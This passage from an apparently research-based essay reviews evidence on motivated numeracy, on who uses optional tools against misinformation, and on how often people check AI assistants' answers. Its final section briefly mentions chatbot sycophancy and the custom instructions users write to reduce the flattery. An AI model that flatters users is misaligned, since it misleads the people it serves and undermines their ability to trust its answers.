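Some attempts to repeat this result have succeeded and others have failed. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four successes. Kahan and Peters found the effect again with 1,596 people, and Washburn and Skitka extended it to topics such as nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood found it in three studies about firearms, and Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians who read about climate change.

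Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, give a much less favourable count: one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. Their list omits the studies by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood. The failures also don't all deserve equal weight, since one had just 55 participants.

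Connor and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard these results are to classify. Their 746 participants, most of them British, saw tables about either a skin cream or a stricter immigration policy. People did better when the right answer about immigration suited their worldview, but this advantage didn't grow with numeracy. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they reproduced only the bias towards one's own side, not its increase with numeracy. They had planned for 1,600 people but ran out of money, and everyone spent about ten minutes researching the topic online first, so they could have missed a real effect of numeracy.

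Kahan and Peters defended the original result along similar lines. They argued that the failed replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and that detecting the effect requires a large, representative sample of Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that draws its members at random from American households. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers Kahan's team had used.

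People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their political side. More numerate people were also more likely to be right, and numeracy helped just as much when the right answer was unwelcome. The statistical interaction, which measures whether the political advantage changes with numeracy, was 0.002 (p = .94), whereas the sophistication effect would make it clearly positive.

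The results for gun control alone support the original claim even less. People below the median for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for people above the median. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, but the interaction wasn't statistically significant (p = .089) and each topic had fewer than 500 people, so the results don't show that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. Only taxation showed anything like the original pattern, and that wasn't significant either (p = .069).

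This is the best single test of the effect, because it used the sample the effect's defenders had asked for and covered five topics instead of one. It doesn't explain why several other teams found the effect. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants also found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, which makes it harder to attribute the null result to chance.

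### Protecting an identity or trusting what you know?

Even where the effect appears, identity may not be the cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that numerate people might rely more on what they already believe about a topic. Suppose a liberal and a conservative have both read a lot about gun control and reached opposite conclusions. Each has some reason to doubt a table of data that contradicts their view, even if neither cares what their friends think. If numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs, an experiment that sorts people by party will find a larger gap between the parties among numerate people, even if no one is protecting an identity.

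Stagnaro and colleagues checked this by asking people about their prior beliefs as well as their politics. After taking prior beliefs into account, they found that people were still 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, so prior beliefs did not fully account for the political bias in these data. People were a further 6 points more accurate when the answer matched what they already believed. Neither advantage depended on numeracy, which suggests that numerate people don't rely on prior beliefs more than others do.

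In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), prior beliefs affected people's answers much more than politics did. In the experiment, run in October 2020, 1,500 Americans read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever answer the numbers supported, regardless of numeracy. One table, intended as politically neutral, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When the right answer was that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of people got it right. When the same numbers supported the opposite answer, 91% got it wrong. Nearly everyone had heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and most seem to have answered from memory.

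*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) found some support for the idea that numerate people rely more on prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 Americans tables or diagrams about guns or skin cream. More numerate people showed no more bias when sorted by politics, but they did when sorted by what they had believed beforehand. This was true for guns and even for skin cream, which about 57% of the people shown skin cream data had expected to make rashes worse.

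But this second analysis was unplanned, and the published odds ratios imply that less numerate people were less likely to read the gun data correctly when the data supported their views than when the data contradicted them. Neither motivated reasoning nor reliance on prior beliefs predicts that. Overall accuracy was about 50%, so careless answers may have contributed to the pattern.

People misread the table both when they are protecting an identity and when they are trusting their memory. For a safeguard, the reason matters less than whether their prior belief is true. Someone who misreads a single misleading table because they remember good evidence may end up with a more accurate view than someone who reads it correctly and believes it. The table task measures errors of interpretation, so it can overstate how much well-informed people need a safeguard and understate the harm to people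 whose prior beliefs are false.

### Newer tests

The most recent experiments, all from Britain, also find a bias that doesn't grow with numeracy. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) improved on the usual design by showing each person two tables, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon emissions and one in which they increased them. The researchers could then calculate a bias score for each person. Someone who accepts the table with the result they like and doubts the other gets a high score, while someone who treats both alike gets zero.

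People's attitudes to regulation predicted the direction of their bias, but only weakly (correlations of .09 among 556 people and .11 among 1,198). The link was no stronger among people high in need for cognition or, in the larger study, among numerate people; the smaller study was inconclusive about numeracy. More numerate people were better at recognising that the two tables supported opposite conclusions, so numeracy seems to have reduced confusion about the evidence without changing which side they took.

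*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern. In its two experiments, with about 1,000 people each, the political table was about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. In the first experiment, highly numerate people read a skin cream table correctly 89% of the time and the political table 68% of the time. In the second, they scored 85% on the skin cream table and 75% on the political one. People with low numeracy scored between 40% and 47% on both topics.

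Numerate people did not favour their own side any more than others did, so this drop was not the sophistication effect. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that a political topic makes people less willing to do the analysis. Another possible explanation is that people who are already doing no better than chance have little accuracy to lose. Numerate people made more errors when the subject was political, but still far fewer than everyone else.

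Gustafsson and colleagues also showed participants the same table a second time, with help. In the first experiment, participants read an explanation of how to calculate the proportions, along with the results. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but much of the bias remained. In the second, the percentages appeared in the table, and accuracy rose from 51% to 72%. Before seeing the percentages, participants with strongly authoritarian right-wing views were right 64% of the time when the data showed that prayer rooms increased extremism and 31% of the time when the data showed the opposite. With the percentages, they were right 64% and 62% of the time, respectively.

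No comparison group saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But a fixed determination to protect an identity should not disappear once the division is done, so many of these people probably fell back on their beliefs because the problem was hard. Making the numbers larger or rounder may not be enough, since Gustafsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which easier numbers raised accuracy but left most of the bias.

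### Who needs help with political questions?

Even if the sophistication effect is real, skilled people may not make the most errors. In Kahan's results, numerate people were more biased but also more accurate overall, because they did better than others when the answer was welcome and no worse when it was unwelcome.

A made-up example shows that more biased people don't always have a greater need for safeguards. Suppose people read 100 political tables, and the right answer suits their politics in half of them. In the first scenario, bias grows with skill, as Kahan found. In the second, bias is the same for everyone, with a gap of 10 points, close to what Stagnaro and colleagues found.

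| Scenario | Group | Correct when welcome / unwelcome | Total errors | Errors due to political bias | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias grows with skill | Skilled | 80% / 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Bias grows with skill | Less skilled | 50% / 40% | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| Equal bias | Skilled | 80% / 70% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Equal bias | Less skilled | 50% / 40% | 55 | 5 | 50 |

("Errors due to political bias" are those that would disappear if people read unwelcome tables as accurately as welcome ones.)

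In both scenarios, less skilled people make more errors and have more to gain from a safeguard that helps with the arithmetic, such as percentages in the table. The scenarios differ only in who needs protection from political bias. Skilled people need it four times as much as others if bias grows with skill, but everyone needs it equally if bias is the same at every skill level.

This changes what it means for an opt-in tool to attract mainly skilled users. Suppose a tool attracts the same users as in the earlier example (80 of the 200 skilled people and 40 of the 800 others, or 12% overall) and completely removes their political bias. If bias grows with skill, the tool removes 22.5% of all errors due to bias, because its users include many of the people who need it most. If bias is the same at every skill level, the tool removes 12% of those errors. The covariance is zero, and the tool's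 only problem is that too few people use it. Neither case supports the worry that the tool misses the people who need it most.

On current evidence, the equal-bias scenario is closer to the truth, at least for numeracy. But the calculation assumes that people use the tool as readily when they expect an unwelcome answer as when they expect a welcome one. The students in Taber and Lodge's study preferred sources they agreed with, and someone who consults a fact-checker only when they expect it to support them will avoid few of the errors that bias causes.

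It is also less clear whether the same conclusion applies to political knowledge, the kind of sophistication that Taber and Lodge measured. In the table task, people choose between two answers and have no argument to rebut. A fact-check usually comes with reasons, and a well-informed reader has more knowledge to dispute them with. Someone who is no more biased than others when reading a table could still be better at explaining away a correction.

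## Who uses optional tools against misinformation and error?

Researchers have had time to record who uses fact-checking websites, browser extensions that rate news sources, hint buttons in learning software and feed settings on social media, because all of these are older than AI assistants. Uptake ranges from about 1% for one browser extension to roughly three quarters for the unfollow button. When uptake is low, people may not know the tool exists, not want it, be unable to find it, or find it and then lose the setting. These causes need different remedies, and low uptake alone doesn't show that a tool misses the people who need it most.

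### Fact-checks

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler) measured how many people who read false stories looked them up on a fact-checking site. The researchers used about five weeks of browsing records from around the election, from 2,525 Americans who had agreed to let a survey company track their computers. They looked for visits to 490 websites that journalists and other researchers had identified as untrustworthy, and to four fact-checking sites, including PolitiFact and Snopes.

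| | Read a fact-check | Read no fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Visited an untrustworthy site | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Visited none | 6.7% | 49.0% |

About 42% of the people who visited an untrustworthy site also read at least one fact-check, compared with 12% of everyone else. This contradicts the worry that people exposed to misinformation are less likely to read fact-checks, probably because some people read a lot of political news of every quality. Among Trump supporters, 80% of those who read the most hard news visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 31% of those who read the least.

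A fact-check helps most if it rebuts a false claim the person has read. Guess and colleagues matched some of the untrustworthy articles to fact-checks that rebutted them. Of the 111 people who read one of these articles, only 3 read the rebuttal.

It is hard to tell why the other 108 didn't. Some may have read the article before the fact-check existed, since Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) found in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* that fact-checkers miss many election rumours or get to them late. Others may have believed the article and seen no reason to look further. The records also leave out anything people saw on a phone, on television or in a Facebook feed, so a few may have seen the correction there.

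Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, found a clearer mismatch in the 2020 election between who could benefit from corrections and who saw them. In a survey experiment with 3,847 Americans, a short fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about election fraud made people less likely to believe them, whether or not they approved of Trump. The researchers then used browsing records from 1,596 people, and a language model to classify the articles, to measure how often people saw similar corrections in ordinary life. Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged the fraud claims with evidence, and Trump supporters saw 3.5, although both groups read about the same amount of news.

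A small number of very heavy readers inflate these averages. The share of people who saw at least one such article differed much less (45% of Biden supporters and 36% of Trump supporters). Still, the people most likely to hold the false belief saw the least evidence against it, which is consistent with the worry. The gap came mainly from Trump supporters reading less about election fraud and choosing different outlets. They weren't necessarily avoiding corrections, since someone who is bored by a topic will also miss corrections about it.

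### Do people want checked news?

The nuisance of visiting a separate site may not be the only reason people skip fact-checks. *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2021) measured demand for a newsletter with fact-checks built in. The researchers offered about 4,100 Joe Biden voters a weekly newsletter with the top three stories about Biden's economic rescue plan from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Half were told that the researchers would check every story and flag any inaccuracies. Among the rest, 49.7% signed up. The sign-up rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with the checks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

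The checks could have been useful, since nearly 60% of the people offered the plain newsletter expected at least one of its three stories to contain an error, and about 95% had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check. The average response was weak because two groups reacted in opposite ways. Fact-checking reduced sign-ups by 6.2 percentage points, from 59.7%, among people who called themselves very liberal, and increased them by 4.5 points, from 45%, among everyone else. When a smaller group got the same offer with stories from Fox News, a conservative channel, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 points, from 34.3%.

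The very liberal group did believe that fact-checking made the MSNBC newsletter more accurate. A reader who cares only about accuracy can ignore the flags, so adding them should never make the newsletter less attractive. Chopra and his co-authors conclude that some people read news partly to have their views confirmed. But the experiment covered only one topic and one party, and the researchers did not preregister the comparison by strength of ideology. Even with the checks, the very liberal group was slightly more likely to sign up than the moderates (about 53.5% against 49.5%). A publisher adding fact-checks to a partisan newsletter would lose some committed readers but still reach many of them.

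### Ratings of news sources

Rating a whole outlet takes less work than checking each story, and a reader sees the rating before opening the article. NewsGuard, a browser extension, puts a coloured shield beside links to news sites in search results and social media feeds. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Sites with 60 or more get a green shield, and the rest get a red one.

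In the summer of 2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested the extension on a national sample of Americans, offering a randomly chosen group an incentive to install it (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). About 1% of the control group already had it.

The incentive greatly increased installation, though the paper's figures conflict. In the main results, 95% of the encouraged group passed a first installation check, while a passage on methods puts installation at 53% to 57%. Even the lower figure is around fifty times the unprompted rate. The participants were paid survey panellists, and the researchers had already asked them whether they would be willing to install an extension, so a company couldn't expect the same response from the public. But the result suggests that few of the people without NewsGuard had strong objections to it. They may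 never have heard of it, or may have had no particular reason to install it. Among those who did install it, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, but only 41% said they liked it.

On average, the labels didn't improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in false stories. Nearly two thirds of the 968 people whose browsing the researchers could observe had visited no unreliable site in the weeks beforehand, so the labels had little to warn them about. But among the tenth of people with the worst news diets, the average NewsGuard score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% while the labels were working, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free service ended.

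Aslett and colleagues call this result suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. They ran the analysis after finding no average effect, and a tenth of 968 is only about 97 people, some of whom were in the control group. NewsGuard also supplied both the labels and the scores used to judge the outcome. A separate study gives reason to doubt that bad ratings put readers off. In *Do People Value More Informative News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) found that Americans who learned that an outlet makes false claims wanted its news no less than before. If the improvement is real, though, the tool does almost nothing for most people but helps the few who need it most. Whether those few install it would then matter much more than how many people install it overall.

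### Asking for help in learning software

Intelligent tutoring systems mark each mistake, so students don't have to spot their own errors, and the hint button is on the same screen. *Limitations of Student Control* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2000) found that students often didn't ask for a hint even after several errors, though they probably knew about the button.

Students may have sensible reasons not to want a hint. Guessing again can be quicker than reading one, especially on a multiple-choice question, and some students fear, sometimes correctly, that the software will penalise them for asking. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, Laurence Holt describes a classroom where the software counted watching an explanatory video as a hint and deducted points for it, and few students watched any.

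Using help more doesn't guarantee more learning. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, describes an automated tutor that gave students feedback on how they sought help, which led them to use hints more deliberately. But according to *When Students Should Seek Help*, personalised support of this kind has not made students better at the subject. The same paper lists prior knowledge, motivation, self-regulation and how much mental effort the task takes among the factors that affect who seeks help.

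Holt's "5 percent" comes from a study of Khan Academy, a maths practice website, across 99 American school districts. Students who used it as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week, gained 0.26 standard deviations in maths, equivalent to several months of extra schooling. Only 4.7% of students did so. Suppose that the software caused the whole of that gain and that everyone else gained nothing. The average gain across all students would then be

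0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations

which is too small for a school to notice. The software may not even have caused all of the 0.26, since motivated students both practise more and learn more.

This 4.7% measures sustained use, so it isn't comparable with the 1% who had NewsGuard. A student who practised for 20 minutes every week would count among the other 95%. Whether to practise also isn't always the student's decision. Holt cites a Harvard study of a similar program, DreamBox, in which differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Korbey (2025), writing in the same magazine, reports that American teachers have trouble finding time for maths practice because they have to cover more than two dozen standards in each grade. Better reminders to students would do little to solve that problem.

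### Settings on social media

The highest uptake figures come from Britain. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,067 UK adults in January 2023 about seven tools that social media platforms offer (*Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*). More than 80% of respondents had used at least one. Most of the tools protect people from abuse or upsetting content, but the option to switch off a personalised feed also affects what news and opinions users see.

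| Tool | Had heard of it | Had used it, among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfollowing an account | over 90% | over 85% |
| Blocking an account | over 90% | over 80% |
| Reporting content | 86% | about 60% |
| Hiding reactions and replies | 53% | over 70% |
| Switching off the personalised feed | 40% | over 70% |

More people failed to use the feed setting because they didn't know about it than because they were reluctant to use it. Sixty per cent had never heard of it, but more than 70% of those who had heard of it had used it. Telling everyone about the setting would probably not raise use to 70%, because the people who already know about it are likely to be those who wanted such a setting.

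People who know a setting exists may still struggle to find it. Bright and colleagues describe an American study by Hsu and others (2020) in which participants wanted to use feed settings but had trouble finding them. Once they did, 94% changed at least one. Some then misunderstood what they had changed. A quarter thought turning off personalised advertising on Facebook would reduce the number of adverts, when it only changes which ones appear.

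The British figures also include anyone who has ever used a tool, so someone who tried a chronological feed once, years ago, would count as a user.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

That kind of reset became the subject of a Dutch court case, and Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* sets out the legal background. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what each user will want to see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain how they recommend content and to let users change it easily. Article 25 bans "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users or interfere with their free choice.

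In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta's Irish subsidiary under these rules. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but Bits of Freedom argued that it was hard to reach and that the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them or moved between sections. People who switched also lost some of the platforms' ordinary functions. Bits of Freedom asked for an urgent ruling because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election.

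On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling when they close its apps or move around in them. It also ordered Meta to put the option within easy reach on the home pages and in the short-video sections. Users have to take a deliberate step to select this feed, and the court did not accept that they deliberately reverse that choice by opening another part of the app. It found that having to choose again every time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

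Meta argued that any order should apply only until the election a few weeks later, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that these two arguments together would have meant never making the changes. Meta received an extension to the end of December. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) dates the lasting choice from 1 January 2026, while Fabbri gives 6 January. About 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems.

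Meta also appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew all its objections except the procedural ones. On 10 March 2026, the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by the summer of 2026, when Fabbri wrote. The court will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but if Meta wins, it might be able to bring back the version that users have in the rest of the EU.

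A setting that resets after each session can make a popular option look unwanted. Suppose that 20% of users would like a feed without profiling, but each selects it in only one session in ten. If all users have the same number of sessions, the feed would be used in 2% of them, and an executive could reasonably conclude that almost nobody cares about it. Making the choice permanent would raise use to 20%, even though no more people wanted the feed. If only 1% of users wanted it, the same change would raise use to only 1%.

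Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have gained, and neither Fabbri nor Bits of Freedom says how many Dutch users have switched. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research on how often people use such settings, including the switch to a feed without profiling. Higher uptake would not show whether the setting makes anyone better informed. According to Bits of Freedom, the new feed shows posts in chronological order from the accounts a person follows, and some people follow unreliable accounts.

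### How much depends on skill?

Much of this research only counts users, and some of it compares people by politics or by the news they read. Most of it was not designed to test whether skilled people use the tools more.

| Study | Tool or content | Selection by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Fact-checking sites | Not shown; readers of untrustworthy sites were likelier to use them |
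| Lavigne and colleagues | Articles challenging fraud claims | Not shown; the difference was political |
| Chopra and colleagues | Fact-checked newsletter | Not shown; strength of ideology mattered |
| Aslett and colleagues | NewsGuard | Small; installers had more education and digital literacy |
| Education Next | Maths practice software | Mixed; present for one program, absent for another |
| Bright and colleagues | Seven social media tools | Small, and only for blocking and unfollowing |

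The NewsGuard trial is the most informative of these because it measured both skill and need. People who installed the extension when encouraged were slightly more educated, better paid and more digitally literate than those who didn't. They had also been reading slightly more news from unreliable sources, so they had slightly more use for the tool.

In maths software, the evidence of selection comes from Zearn, another practice program. Its heaviest users in Washington, DC, were more likely to come from high-income areas and less likely to be pupils whom schools considered at risk. Area income and at-risk status measure social advantage rather than mathematical ability, although advantage and ability are often correlated. The Khan Academy study found no particular pattern across groups of students.

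In the British survey, each additional standard deviation of digital literacy was associated with 31% higher odds of having unfollowed someone. If 85% of people with average literacy had done so, the figure would be about 81% for people one standard deviation below average and 88% for those one standard deviation above. That gap is much smaller than the one between 5% and 40% in the earlier example of 1,000 AI users. Digital literacy had no detectable association with the use of feed settings.

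But Bright and colleagues made these comparisons only among people who had heard of each tool. Sixty percent of respondents had not heard of the feed setting, and if less skilled people are less likely to have heard of it, the analysis would not show that. The survey also measured digital literacy with easy tasks such as sending an email, and reached only people who answer online surveys, so it provides little evidence about the least skilled.

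Experience of harm mattered more than literacy. People who had directly received harmful content had twice the odds of having adjusted what their feed shows them, even after the researchers accounted for how worried they were about online harm. Bright and colleagues call this learning "the hard way". People can learn this way from abuse because they know when they have received it, but someone who believes a false story doesn't know they have been misled.

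## Who checks the answers of AI assistants?

Checking an AI assistant's answer should be easier than using most of the older tools, because many assistants put links to their sources beside the answer and users don't have to install an extension or search through a settings menu. In surveys, most people say they check AI answers at least some of the time, but browsing records show that people seldom open the links. Both findings can be true, but neither shows whether the people who check would have made few mistakes anyway.

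### Links beside the answer

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports the lowest figure. It covers 900 American adults who shared their browsing records for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI-generated summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary.

Pew inferred each click from the next address a person visited, and looked only for the first three links in each summary. It also collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Pew could therefore have missed some clicks, but clicking was probably still uncommon.

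The 1% is a share of visits, not of people. About 58% of the 900 people saw at least one summary, and those who did saw roughly 24 each on average. If each of them clicked a source 1% of the time, about a fifth of them would have opened at least one source during the month. The same 1% could come from a few people who click very often.

People were also less likely to click an ordinary search result when the page had a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and more likely to stop browsing (26% against 16%). Some of this difference may come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries rather than from the summaries themselves. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, compared with 18% of all searches, and a short paragraph can be enough to answer a simple question.

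Chatbot users don't seem much more inclined to use links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references to them. Even on ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, and students accepted answers without checking even from Qwen, the chatbot with the least accurate references.

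Ouyang and Narechania suspect a "trust gap", in which people accept answers that merely sound plausible. They may be right, but the study had only 12 students, who could judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from memory. It is also unclear whether the rates are per answer or per reference. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked 12% of those, they opened about one source per answer, which is quite diligent.

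### A few people do most of the clicking

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded how often each person clicked. It gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Four of the answers came with links to real and mostly accurate sources. Participants opened a link in 26% of these tasks, but very few of them behaved like the average:

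| Tasks (out of 4) in which the person opened a source | Actual number of people | Number expected if everyone had the same 26% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 93 |
| 1 | 33 | 130 |
| 2 | 18 | 68 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 |
| 4 | 45 | 1 |

Most people never opened a source, while the 45 who always did account for 57% of the tasks with a click. Whether someone checks therefore seems to depend much more on the person than on the question. This difference between people may not be lasting, since some participants in an online study are just in a hurry that day. In a separate study, where participants described their thoughts aloud as they worked, the click rate was 64%, so many people evidently can check when they know a researcher is paying attention.

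People may also check more when checking takes less effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers a fact-checking tool that let them open the evidence with one click, in the same window as the AI's verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when the AI also explained its verdict in words, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on the explanations instead. But their task was to decide whether to accept the verdict or call for more research, so they had a stronger reason to look at the evidence than most people have at home.

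### What people say they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) asked a national sample to describe in their own words whether they check, and received 890 usable answers. Both surveys took place in May 2025. A third source, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), is a qualitative study of AI users.

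| Survey | Always check | Check some of the time | Rarely or never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Kelley and colleagues | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | 38% | 51% | 11% |

(The middle figure for Kelley and colleagues includes the 28% who answered "yes" without saying how often.)

The share of people who always check ranges from 1% to 38%, probably in large part because the surveys used different questions. Warren and colleagues listed seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend or relative, and asked how often people took each. Few people take all seven every time or never take any. A survey that asks an open question leaves people to decide what counts as checking. None of these figures reliably measures uptake, though all three surveys suggest that selective checking is the norm.

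Selective checking is consistent with the browsing records. Someone who looks into one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they sometimes check, and they may never click the links in the answers. The most common method in Warren's survey was to look up more information online, which click rates mostly miss. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers how they had used AI in their jobs. When the workers described how they thought critically about the output, 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources, and only 23 mentioned inspecting the references it cited.

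Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, but knowing this doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. In Warren's survey, 81% of users had encountered an inaccurate answer in the previous month, and 70% of Kelley's respondents said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When Kelley and colleagues showed people possible warning messages, participants disliked general reminders that AI can be wrong and preferred advice to verify the results, though some wanted to know how.

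The main reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues for skipping checks were that they use AI for unimportant things, that they trust it, and that checking would take up the time AI was supposed to save. A few had checked at first but stopped after the answers kept turning out to be right. That is a sensible way to judge a source, provided the later questions are no harder than the early ones.

### Questions inside the conversation

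A user can also test an answer within the chat by asking the assistant to explain its reasoning or by pointing out something it missed. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes the assistant Claude, looked for such behaviour in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A language model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours.

In 30% of the conversations, users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong", but the 30% presumably includes users who asked for something else, so the share who asked for criticism is probably lower. But someone who has saved such a request in their settings doesn't need to repeat it in every chat.

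Claude produced a document, a program or something similar in 12% of the conversations. Users gave more direction in these conversations (for instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal) but scrutinised the result less. They were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, but also that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks and that users may test the result elsewhere, by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. Combining documents and programs in these figures hides the fact that users soon notice when a program crashes, but not when a report contains a false number, unless somebody looks it up.

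Anthropic found that users who refined Claude's answers over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and it advises people to stay in the conversation for longer. But longer conversations also give users more chances to question the reasoning. If each user message had a 3% chance of doing so, 6% of conversations with two user messages would contain a challenge, compared with 26% of those with ten, even if the users were equally critical. Harder tasks could also lead people both to refine answers and to question them. Anthropic warns that its findings are only correlations.

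The sample probably overstates how often users in general check answers. It included only conversations with several exchanges, and Anthropic expects that its users that week were mostly early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. On the other hand, conversation logs undercount checking because they can't show when a user searches in another window or compares the answer with what they already know.

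### Confidence and the habit of thinking

Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers gives the most detail about when people scrutinise AI output. The workers described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. The table shows several factors that predicted whether they did, with the regression results converted into probabilities for a task in which a person would otherwise have had a 50% chance of thinking critically.

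| Change | New chance of thinking critically |
|---|---|
| One point more confidence that the AI can do the task | 33% |
| One point more confidence in doing the task oneself | 56% |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the AI's answer | 58% |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on one's work | 63% |

Confidence in the AI has the largest effect, and it may be justified. If people feel confident about the tasks that AI does well, they are saving their effort for the others. The results for self-confidence are more worrying. People who doubt that they could do a task themselves, or judge the result, report less scrutiny, and they are probably also less able to notice a mistake in passing. Some of the workers said they found it hard to improve the AI's response in an unfamiliar field. This supports the idea that optional checks miss people who need them, at least if self-confidence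 roughly matches skill, though the two are often only weakly related. The workers also reported their own critical thinking, and confident people may give themselves more credit for it.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the tendency to check AI answers as a trait. Their 13-item questionnaire covers verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on the consequences of relying on it. Scores were fairly stable over one to two weeks and strongly related to need for cognition, so people who say they check AI answers tend to be people who enjoy thinking.

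About 190 people then judged whether statements from a chatbot were correct. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire said they had verified more of the statements, but scores explained only about 2% of the variation in checking. Someone in the top half for the trait would have about a 55% chance of being in the top half for checking, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Scores explained 6% of the variation in accuracy.

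High scorers did clearly better when the chatbot's link was broken, irrelevant or missing, but scores made no significant difference to accuracy when a statement came with a working link to relevant evidence. Lau and colleagues think that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, although the instructions said they didn't need to. They may instead have been more willing to commit to an answer, which would have helped them because this measure counted "unsure" as a failure. If the first explanation is right, reliable links would most help people who don't look for evidence themselves. But the difference between the two situations is only borderline significant, and participants in an experiment about checking may open links that they would ignore at home.

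### Custom instructions and study modes

Some safeguards require users to do more than click a setting. ChatGPT users who want less flattery can write custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. According to OpenAI's help page, they do this by opening the personalisation menu in settings, making sure that customisation is on and typing the instructions into a box. The instructions stay in place, unlike the choice in Meta's old feed setting. But the box starts empty, so users have to know that sycophancy exists, suspect that it affects their own chats and think of wording that reduces it.

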